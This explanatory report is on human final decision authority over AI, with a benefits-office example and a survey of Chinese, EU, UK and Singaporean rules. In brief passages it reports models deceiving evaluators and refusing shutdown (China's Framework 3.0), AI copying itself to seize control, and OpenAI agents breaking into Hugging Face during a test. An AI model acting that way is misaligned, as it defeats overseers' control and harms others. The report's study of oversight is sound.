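# Human Final Decision Authority in AI Systems: Critical Stages, Control Thresholds and Time to Intervene

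## What it means for a person to have the final decision

Human final decision authority is the principle that a person, not an AI system, makes the final choice in important decisions and may reject whatever the system proposes. It applies both to software that recommends decisions about someone's income or liberty and to AI systems that act on their own.

Suppose a benefits office runs a program overnight that compares each claimant's declared income with tax records and proposes stopping the payment wherever the two disagree. At 9 a.m. an official opens a list of 140 proposals. She signs them, and at noon the office sends the bank a payment file without those 140 people. Who decided to stop their payments?

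On paper, she made the decision. The order carries her name, and the program had no legal power to stop anything. But the program had already chosen which records to compare and which claimants to list. If she signed mainly because the proposal came from the program, the process is effectively automated, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. EU data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Under official guidelines cited in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation cannot escape that restriction by "fabricating human involvement", and the person's part has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Her signature alone therefore doesn't establish that she made the decision. The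 real decision may lie with whoever wrote the matching rule, or with the manager who gave one official 140 cases and three hours.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance that two bodies under the country's internet regulator published in September 2025. It calls for a "human control system" at "critical stages of AI systems", with the aim that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Almost every one of these terms needs a definition before anyone can check whether an office or an AI developer complies.

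### The basic terms

Final decision authority is the power of a named person to determine an outcome, including by rejecting the AI system's proposal. The person is named so that a claimant knows whom to ask about the decision, which they would not if authority belonged to "the department".

A critical stage is a point in a system's development or operation after which serious harm becomes likely or hard to undo, so a person must decide before the system passes it. In the benefits office, that point comes just before noon. Back pay can replace the money later, but it may not get back a flat the claimant lost in the meantime.

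A control threshold is a preset value of a score, quantity or capability at which the system must stop, slow down or hand over to a person. The office might set one at a certain size of income mismatch. Handing a case over is called a referral, and the person who receives it, the reviewer, may accept, change or reject the output. The EDPS gives the example of welfare cases, in which the software should alert a person and, if necessary, transfer the decision when income records contradict a declaration or a claimant's hardship is undocumented. It also warns against assuming that software will do this on its own. A program can register high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody built a way to hand the case over.

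The intervention window runs from when a person receives the alert to the last moment when acting can still change the outcome. The official's window is three hours for the whole list, or about 77 seconds per claimant if she does nothing else. She overrides the program when she departs from its recommendation.

Two more phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can interrupt. The benefits official is in the loop. She would be on the loop if the program removed claimants from the payment file itself and she could restore them before noon. The first arrangement, in which payments continue unless she approves a stop, is safer only if she uses the pause to judge the case. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that "human in the loop"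 can also describe someone whose job is to approve a result that a computer has already fixed. In some systems, they write, people are there "to check a box", and nobody designed the system to respond to their judgment.

### Authority, control, oversight and responsibility

Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood distinguish them by timing and level. Control happens before or during operation, through technical or day-to-day operational means, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It finds failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one.

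In the benefits office, the official who can hold back the noon file exercises control. An auditor who samples last month's stopped payments and a panel that hears appeals exercise oversight. Both can be valuable, but neither can prevent payments from being stopped today. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. An alarm that flags an unusual surge in stopped payments helps claimants only if the person who hears it can also hold back the file.

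Authority is a right, and a person can hold it without the practical ability to exercise it. If the file had gone to the bank at midnight, the official would still have been entitled to refuse at nine, but her refusal would have changed nothing. Conversely, a database administrator may be able to restore any payment with one command but have no right to do so. A person has final decision authority in the full sense only if they have both the right and the ability to decide while the decision can still affect the outcome.

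Responsibility means answering for the result. Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as a separate requirement, which oversight can help to meet but does not guarantee. A useful rule for assigning it comes from the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues, whom Wang and Liu (2026), in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, cite. Nobody should carry responsibility for more than they have authority over, and nobody should hold authority over more than they are able to handle. As an ordering:

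responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

An official who is responsible for 140 signatures but had time to study only ten cases has far more responsibility than ability. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, the office should either give her fewer cases to sign or move the responsibility to whoever set the number.

It isn't always obvious whether a person's job is oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector. The inspector provides oversight if the automatic line and the inspector are treated as two systems, and control if they are treated as one. They regard this choice as one for management, and one that affects how the system runs. For the benefits office, treating the process as a single system seems better, since the claimant receives a single decision and has no interest in which part of the process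 produced it.

When more than one person reviews a decision, no reviewer's decision is final unless there is a procedure for resolving disagreements. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal or other high-impact effects, such as "withdrawal of funds". In case the reviewers disagree, the EDPS asks for a documented tie-breaking procedure, with senior management as the last resort where necessary.

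### Four conditions

An official with the right to refuse can use it only if she has information, time, competence and the power to refuse without penalty. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the EDPS builds on, give a different list of requirements: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, agency and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. The EDPS deals with time and expertise separately, among the things an organisation must provide, which makes sense because an official can't reduce her own caseload.

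Information is the easiest to withhold by accident. If the screen shows only a name, a risk score and a "confirm" button, the official can't tell whether the mismatch reflects undeclared work or a tax record from the wrong year. In its checklist, the EDPS asks for a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision, a confidence score beside each output, and evidence linking the decision to its grounds. More explanation is only a partial remedy. The EDPS cautions that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases while leaving its blind spots hidden, and the official's judgment matters most in unusual cases.

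The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a picture shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the picture shows an offence. Similarly, the benefits official can confirm within 77 seconds that two income figures disagree, but finding out why may take a telephone call. The EDPS proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review.

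A competent reviewer needs to understand both the subject and the system. An official who knows benefits law but not the program may miss that it treats a one-off redundancy payment as a monthly wage, while a data analyst might notice this but not know that the law disregards such payments. Manheim and Homewood set a fairly high standard, under which the person should generally understand the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Few benefits offices could expect that of every reviewer. A more modest check, from the EDPS checklist, is to test periodically whether reviewers can still decide cases without the software's help.

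The last condition is the power to refuse without penalty, which an office can take away without changing its formal rules. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the formal authority to override the category. The EDPS recounts that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The advisers lacked several of the conditions, but where a manager had banned overrides, more time and training would not have restored their authority.

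In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, incentives undermined human review. The system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. Investigations found that many staff processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Such targets can deter employees from overriding a system even when they are allowed to, because each override makes the target harder to meet.

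Fear can have the same effect even without a policy. The EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to override the system because it might later turn out to have been right. If the benefits official overrides a correct proposal, the mistake is visibly hers, but if she signs a wrong one, she can blame the program. To counter this, the EDPS asks employers to write the right to override into the job description. It also asks for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a reviewer who suspects a systemic fault halt the whole system without reprisal. In the benefits office, this authority may matter more than the right to override, because if the program has misread a tax field, the official needs to stop the run rather than reject proposals one at a time.

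### Four reasons, and the designs they call for

People defend the principle for at least four reasons, and the reasons don't lead to the same system.

The most common reason for giving a person the final decision is that she will catch the machine's mistakes. On this view, the office should send the official the cases where she is likely to do better than the program, and should measure whether she does. If her reviews add errors, that is a reason to remove her from the process. This could happen because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The hope that a person will catch mistakes also doesn't justify using a bad program. The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have fixed it.

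Accountability is a different aim. When a system learns from data and many companies and officials are involved, it can cause harm for which nobody is clearly answerable. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Wang and Liu address it with the theory of meaningful human control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. The theory requires "tracking", which means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned, and "tracing", which means that its actions can be followed back to at least one person with adequate technical and moral understanding. This sense of "control" is broader than Manheim and Homewood's because nobody has to operate the system in real time, and the person to whom its actions are traced may be a designer. A design for accountability therefore centres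 on recording which version of the program ran, on what data, who chose the threshold and who signed. Such a design can succeed even if the official never corrects an error, but it can go badly wrong if the office uses her signature to shield the people who bought and configured the program from blame.

Others argue for human decisions out of respect for the person affected. They hold that someone about to lose her income is owed a hearing from another person who can understand her circumstances and be moved by them, even if a program would make fewer errors. This requires contact with the claimant, reasons she can follow, and a reviewer free to depart from the usual result. The EDPS asks for part of this when it requires explanations that let people understand and challenge decisions about them. Such hearings would be expensive, because they would be owed in every serious case, including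 the easy ones that a design for catching errors would leave to the program. It would also be hard to test whether they had served their purpose, because error rates would not show a failure.

The remaining reason is to prevent loss of control, and the Chinese framework's sentence falls under it. Sheehan and Singer found that sentence in an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, where loss of control comes first. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defines loss of control as either an AI system failing to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or people being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene. The framework describes a system whose abilities leap unexpectedly, and which then acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control.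 Signatures on individual benefit payments would help very little in that scenario, where people need to be able to stop the entire system. The framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but a stop button would not give a benefits claimant anyone to talk to.

Manheim and Homewood doubt that a person can always hold this kind of control. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but warn that control and oversight may both be inadequate for many future autonomous systems. If they are right, the last decision people can be sure of making about such a system is whether to build or deploy it.

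## What governments require

Official texts that call for a human decision differ most in whether they are legally binding. China's AI safety frameworks and Singapore's framework for AI agents are guidance. The EU AI Act is law, but its human oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection law in the EU, the UK and China already applies, but it covers only decisions about individuals, such as stopping someone's benefits, and does little to address loss of control over AI systems.

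### China's texts since 2021

In September 2021 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI. Under these norms, people keep full power over their own decisions. They may decline an AI service, and may leave an interaction with an AI system or halt the system at any time. These rights suit someone using a chatbot better than someone claiming benefits. If a benefits office runs a program overnight on a claimant's tax records, she can't usefully decline or leave it, and only someone inside the office could halt it.

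Three years later, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, dealt with loss of control as one risk among many. The last ethical risk it listed was that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from people. For ethical risks, it proposed filtering training data, checking outputs and, in sensitive sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". Such measures help in a crisis but don't give anyone a say in ordinary decisions. The committee also wanted developers to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but gave no figure.

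Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that it added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. The appendix that reserves the final decision to people supports that principle. The appendix's sentence on final authority uses "should", doesn't list the "critical stages", and gives the authority to "humans" rather than to a named person. An office could arguably satisfy the wording with any employee's signature.

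The "circuit breakers and one-click control" that Sheehan and Singer quote from the framework work differently. In ordinary engineering use, a circuit breaker trips automatically when a reading passes a set value, which someone must choose beforehand. One-click control depends on a person noticing the problem in time. The phrase "extreme situations" doesn't specify that value or how much time the person has to intervene.

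Other parts of the framework are more practical. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the committee now organises its safety guidelines by stage of a system's life cycle, whereas version 1.0 organised them by type of organisation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than thirty measures. They include a way to roll back to an earlier version during development, checks on third-party tools at deployment, and logging during operation. A developer could reasonably start from that sequence to identify its own critical stages.

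The internet regulator's announcement (translated by Geopolitechs) describes Framework 2.0 as a technical document of the standards committee, TC260, so Jiang's statement that the appendix "mandates" ultimate human control is too strong. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. But labels are much easier to standardise than a person's authority, so this is only weak evidence that a binding rule on final decisions will follow.

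In May 2026 TC260 issued its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0. The drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing. The guidelines call for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages. They also urge organisations to keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes, so that AI does not excessively replace human decision-making. Judgment and correction are part of routine work, so this applies beyond emergencies. The guidelines object only to excessive replacement, which implies that some is acceptable. The committee calls the document "principle-based and reference", so it isn't binding.

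On 14 September 2026, TC260 updated the framework from version 2.0 to version 3.0 under the internet regulator's guidance, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version still classifies risks and pairs them with technical and governance measures. Its largest structural change concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and AI in physical machines such as robots. Both now have their own entries among the application risks, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026).

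Under an appendix on agents, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and require human approval for high-risk operations. When it retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The approval rule is narrower than the sentence in version 2.0 and easier to apply, because an engineer can more easily attach an approval step to a specific operation, such as deleting a database, than to a "critical stage". Version 3.0 also discusses cases in which models deceived their evaluators and refused shutdown commands, which makes one-click control look less dependable than it did in 2025. China's foreign ministry described the contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

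China has a binding rule on automated decisions in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. When an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision that an organisation makes solely by automated means. The person has to invoke these rights, which don't oblige the organisation to have someone review every case beforehand.

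After the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators wanted quick results and limited its deployment in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the episode and how Chinese guidance can become mandatory standards. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and to shut down and fix any risk as soon as they found it, but this doesn't help if an agent finishes a harmful action, such as deleting files, before anyone looks.

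### Five powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the rules would cover the benefits office's program. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds in some safeguards and specifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. Paragraph 4 lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

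Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The benefits official would need to know that the program misreads one-off redundancy payments. She would also need to see the whole run, because if she sees one claimant at a time, she could miss that the program has proposed 140 stops on a day when it would normally propose 20.

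Point (b) requires that reviewers remain aware of automation bias, which gives them little, if any, power. A provider could probably comply with a warning on the screen and a page in the training manual, and the Act doesn't require evidence that the warning changes what reviewers do.

Point (c) concerns interpreting the output correctly, using the available tools. A score of 0.8 beside a claimant's name might mean an 80 per cent probability of undeclared income, or only that she ranks above 80 per cent of other claimants. If few claimants conceal income, the large majority of those ranked that high may still be innocent.

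Point (d) comes closest to final decision authority. In any particular situation, the person must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These options are available at different times. The official can disregard or override a proposal before noon, while the payment file is still in the office. To reverse it after the file has gone to the bank, the official needs a way to send a late payment, which the program's developer may never have considered.

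Point (e) requires that the person be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe state is the condition a system falls back to when someone stops it or nobody responds. In the benefits office, that ought to mean everyone gets paid. If halting the program also withheld the payment file, the official couldn't use the button without harming every claimant in the file. The Act requires a safe state but leaves the provider to decide what is safe in each setting.

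*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accurately describes Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a set of functional requirements. People must be able to override a high-risk system, but they don't have to decide each case. A system that stops payments by itself while a trained official watches could comply, even though the official is only on the loop. The exception is Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches.

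The benefits office has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 27 also requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work. Article 86 lets people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

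The office therefore has an explicit legal duty to ensure that reviewers have the competence and authority they need, but no explicit duty to give them enough time. "Necessary support" could sensibly be read to include a manageable caseload, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A manager who gives one official 140 cases at nine o'clock could cite that freedom, and a court would have to decide whether the official's oversight was still effective.

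None of this applies yet. The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force in July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits, hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

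### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Until those dates, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the main EU-wide protection against a fully automated decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision when it is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it.

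When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR requires the organisation to let the person at least obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Benefits offices generally act under statute, so a claimant who wants a person to look at her case may have to rely more on national benefits law than on the GDPR.

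The human intervention that Article 22 guarantees usually comes after the program has decided, and only when the person affected asks for it. If an official is meaningfully involved in each decision, the decision isn't solely automated, so Article 22 and its right to human intervention don't apply. An office can therefore avoid the article by giving its reviewers real authority, which is a good outcome, or by merely claiming that they have it. To prevent fabricated involvement, EU guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Since the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment in 2023, a score can itself count as the automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

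The UK inherited Article 22 but has replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, meaning automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but a minister can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

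Failing the test has different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, an organisation whose reviewers only rubber-stamp may have made an unlawful decision unless one of the three exceptions applies. The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK benefits office that admitted its official was just signing a list could therefore often carry on, provided claimants could get a proper review afterwards. That review protects claimants less than a real decision at the start would if their rent is due and they can't wait.

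### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework says that people must remain accountable, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Organisations should therefore define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries" at which an agent waits for a person's approval, especially before sensitive actions.

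There are four kinds of trigger for these checkpoints, as the *Singapore Consensus* lists them:

- high-stakes decisions
- irreversible actions
- outlier behaviour
- boundaries that the user sets

Suppose the benefits office replaced its program with an agent that could write to claimants and change their records. Stopping a payment would be a high-stakes decision, and permanently deleting a claimant's file would be irreversible. Opening the records of people who had never claimed benefits would be outlier behaviour, even though opening a record is usually harmless. The office might also forbid the agent from contacting employers without permission.

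Nobody can list outlier behaviour in advance, so the office has to know what the agent normally does and set a control threshold for how far it may depart from that. The other triggers mostly require somebody to sort actions into categories before the agent starts.

IMDA's guidance is voluntary, but it is more specific than the sentence on final authority in China's Framework 2.0 and much closer to the approval rule for high-risk operations in version 3.0. Checkpoints can still fail if agents send so many requests that people stop reading them. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Singapore's cybersecurity agency and TC260 have both identified a related risk specific to agents, the exploitation of overseers' cognitive limitations.

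### The regimes compared

| Regime | Decisions covered | Who must decide | Powers required | Time to decide | Evidence demanded | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | "Critical stages" of AI systems (2.0); high-risk operations by agents (3.0) | "Humans", unnamed | Final decision; emergency stop; approval of high-risk agent operations | No period in the provisions on final authority or approval | Logging during operation (2.0) | Guidance; may become standards |
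| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 24 | Automated decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | A person, if the individual refuses a solely automated decision | Individual may demand an explanation and refuse | Not addressed | Impact assessment, kept for at least three years | Binding since 2021 |
| EU AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26 | Uses of high-risk AI systems | Nobody case by case, with a biometric exception; trained overseers must be able to step in | Understand, interpret, override, reverse, stop | Only by implication, through "effective" oversight and "necessary support" | Logs for at least six months; rights assessment by public bodies | Binding; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
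| GDPR, Art. 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | No minimum for the reviewer | Impact assessment for extensive profiling that leads to such decisions | Binding since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of decision, with "no meaningful human involvement" | Often nobody at first; a person on request | Representations, human intervention, contest | No minimum for the reviewer | Information to the individual; impact assessment for extensive profiling | Binding; in effect since February 2026 |
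| Singapore, agentic AI framework | Agent actions at checkpoints | A person who approves | Approve or refuse before the action | No period in the provision on checkpoints | Organisation defines its checkpoints | Voluntary |

Binding rules mainly cover the rights of the person affected and the abilities of the overseer. Calls for human approval before an action appear mainly in voluntary texts, so governments generally do not require a human decision at the most critical stages. In the EU, a claimant's strongest protection against a decision no human has reviewed is still Article 22 of the GDPR, which was written with data processing in mind rather than AI agents.

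### Where the numbers are missing

None of these provisions sets a minimum review time per case, a limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle in a shift, or a confidence score below which a system must refer a case to a person. They also don't set a minimum intervention window, a share of errors that reviewers must catch, or an override rate so low that it should count as evidence of rubber-stamping.

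The numbers that do appear measure other things. The AI Act's six months is for keeping logs. The GDPR generally gives an organisation one month to respond when somebody exercises a right under Article 22, but that is a maximum and, if anything, puts pressure on the reviewer to hurry.

There is a reasonable case for laws not to set a minimum review time. A minute may be enough to check whether two incomes match but far too little to judge whether a parent is fit to keep a child, so a single legal minimum would be wrong in nearly all cases. Without one, however, an inspector who finds that the benefits office spends 77 seconds per claimant has no required time to compare that with, and has to argue from words such as "effective" and "meaningful".

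A law could require each deployer to set, justify and publish its own number instead of imposing a universal one. The AI Act already has a similar rule for the AI system itself, since Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not require anyone to declare how accurate the human reviewers are or how much time they have to review a decision.

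## Which stages need a human decision

Neither China's Framework 2.0 nor the EU AI Act lists the points at which a person has to decide, so an organisation must find them for itself. It can start by writing down every step between the data going in and the effect on somebody's life, including steps that nobody in the building thinks of as decisions. It can then ask of each step:

- How much harm would an error do, and to how many people?
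- Could anyone undo the harm, and how soon?
- How uncertain is the result?
- Whose rights are at stake?

For the benefits office, the answers look roughly like this.

| Step | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Uncertainty | Whose rights | Human decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tax records to compare, and how | Wrong proposals every night | Easily before launch; later, only by tracing everyone affected | High for a new version | All claimants | Yes, for each version |
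| Running the comparison overnight | None until someone acts on the list | Yes, by running it again | Low, since it is arithmetic | Nobody's yet | No |
| Approving the 140 proposals | Lost income for each person wrongly listed | Fully, until noon | Varies from case to case | The 140 people listed | Yes, for each claimant |
| Sending the payment file | Missed rent, perhaps a lost flat | The money, yes; the flat, perhaps not | Low, unless the list is unusual | The same people | Yes, for the whole file |

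Somebody approved the matching rule, perhaps months before the official opened her list, and an error there would reach far more people than any single signature of hers. A rough estimate shows by how much:

expected lasting harm = p × n × h

Here p is the probability of an error, n is the number of people one error affects, and h is the harm to each of them that remains after any correction. Suppose a new version of the program has a 2 per cent chance of misreading a tax field, which would wrongly stop 30 payments a night for ten nights before anyone noticed. Then p × n is 0.02 × 300, or six people. If the official has the same 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving one proposal, p × n is 0.02. If the harm per person is equal, approving the new version deserves about 300 times as much care as approving one proposal. Probably few offices divide their time that way.

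The estimate can help allocate attention, but it shouldn't settle whether a person decides at all. It treats a small chance of losing a home as equivalent to a larger chance of a late payment. It also leaves out the argument that someone about to lose her income is owed a hearing even when the program is probably right. Where an error would be severe and hard to undo, a person should decide regardless of the estimate. Where the office can repair an error quickly and completely, it can let the program act and have someone check afterwards. Uncertainty mostly affects how many individual cases go to a reviewer, which depends on the thresholds discussed in the next section.

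Whoever draws up the list will tend to leave out choices that other organisations made, such as how the tax authority records a redundancy payment. To find them, the office can work backwards from one claimant whose payment stopped, asking what would have had to be different for her to be paid and who could have changed it.

### Risk grades in Framework 2.0

The grading system in China's Framework 2.0 could help with this work, although it grades risks from AI applications rather than the steps within them. The grade depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

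The three factors suggest different grades for the benefits program. The scenario is sensitive because people depend on the payments, and the scale may be national. But the program only compares two numbers, so its level of intelligence is very low, and a regulator who gave that factor much weight could grade the program as low-risk. Grading intelligence makes sense if the worry is loss of control, but it is a poor guide to how badly a program can treat a claimant, as Australia's equally simple Robodebt scheme showed. None of the three factors directly measures whether anyone can undo the harm.

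Sheehan and Singer describe the system in Framework 2.0 as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and report that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own fields. In September 2025, TC260 sought drafters for a standard on methods for classifying and grading AI applications. A benefits regulator would still have to decide where "considerable" ends and "major" begins in its own field, and at which grade an official must approve each stopped payment. If it set only the grades, an office could learn that its program was a major risk but not who had to make which decisions.

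### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

In the benefits office, the matching rule is applied before the official signs, but the same organisation controls both steps. When a separate company supplies the score, each side can say that the other made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) faced that situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. It groups each person with similar people and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

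OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

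SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated, so the CJEU had to decide whether a score is a "decision" and whether it affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score, and they assessed the score's effects by looking at how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that calculating a score is an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

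The judges worried that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in the law. OQ could not then demand an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could ask the bank, but it generally wouldn't have the information. Article 22 would therefore fail to protect people in the cases where a machine had the most influence.

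Because the score counts as a decision, calculating it is unlawful unless an Article 22 exception applies, even if the person affected hasn't objected. The CJEU held that a national law providing such an exception must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the result. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law met this standard, because the relevant provision regulated only the use of scores, not their creation. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to settle that point.

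Under the judgment, a person who signs off after a score is produced may not be the one making the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that any involvement of bank staff did not change the outcome, because they followed the scores in almost every credit decision. Similarly, if officials at a benefits office stopped payments for nearly everyone given a bad risk score by a separate fraud agency, the agency would probably have made the decisions already and would need its own legal basis and safeguards. Better training for the officials would help only if it changed how far they relied on the score.

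However, the test leaves a lot open. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, notes that it was not obvious that a score could count as a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders did. "Almost all cases" was enough, but it is unclear whether 70 per cent would be. Agreement is also ambiguous evidence of how much an official relied on the program. An official who telephones every claimant and still agrees with 138 of 140 proposals has relied on it much less than one who signs the same 138 unread. An agreement rate alone can't show whether the official would have decided differently had the score been different, which is what matters.

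### Training, internal use and release

AI developers have a similar problem with timing. Their most visible decision is whether to release a model, but a model can do harm well before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The answers to the four questions differ by stage.

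During research, further training can add abilities that the last round of tests did not cover, so a decision to continue relies on evidence that is already becoming outdated. If containment holds, it limits the harm. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the November document by the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face incident so that the environments where it trains frontier models no longer connect to the live internet.

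Internal deployment deliberately loosens that containment. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. An error could leak data or damage systems, and the public knows nothing about it. Judged by the four questions, internal deployment looks like a critical stage, though a manager might see it as just letting colleagues try a new tool.

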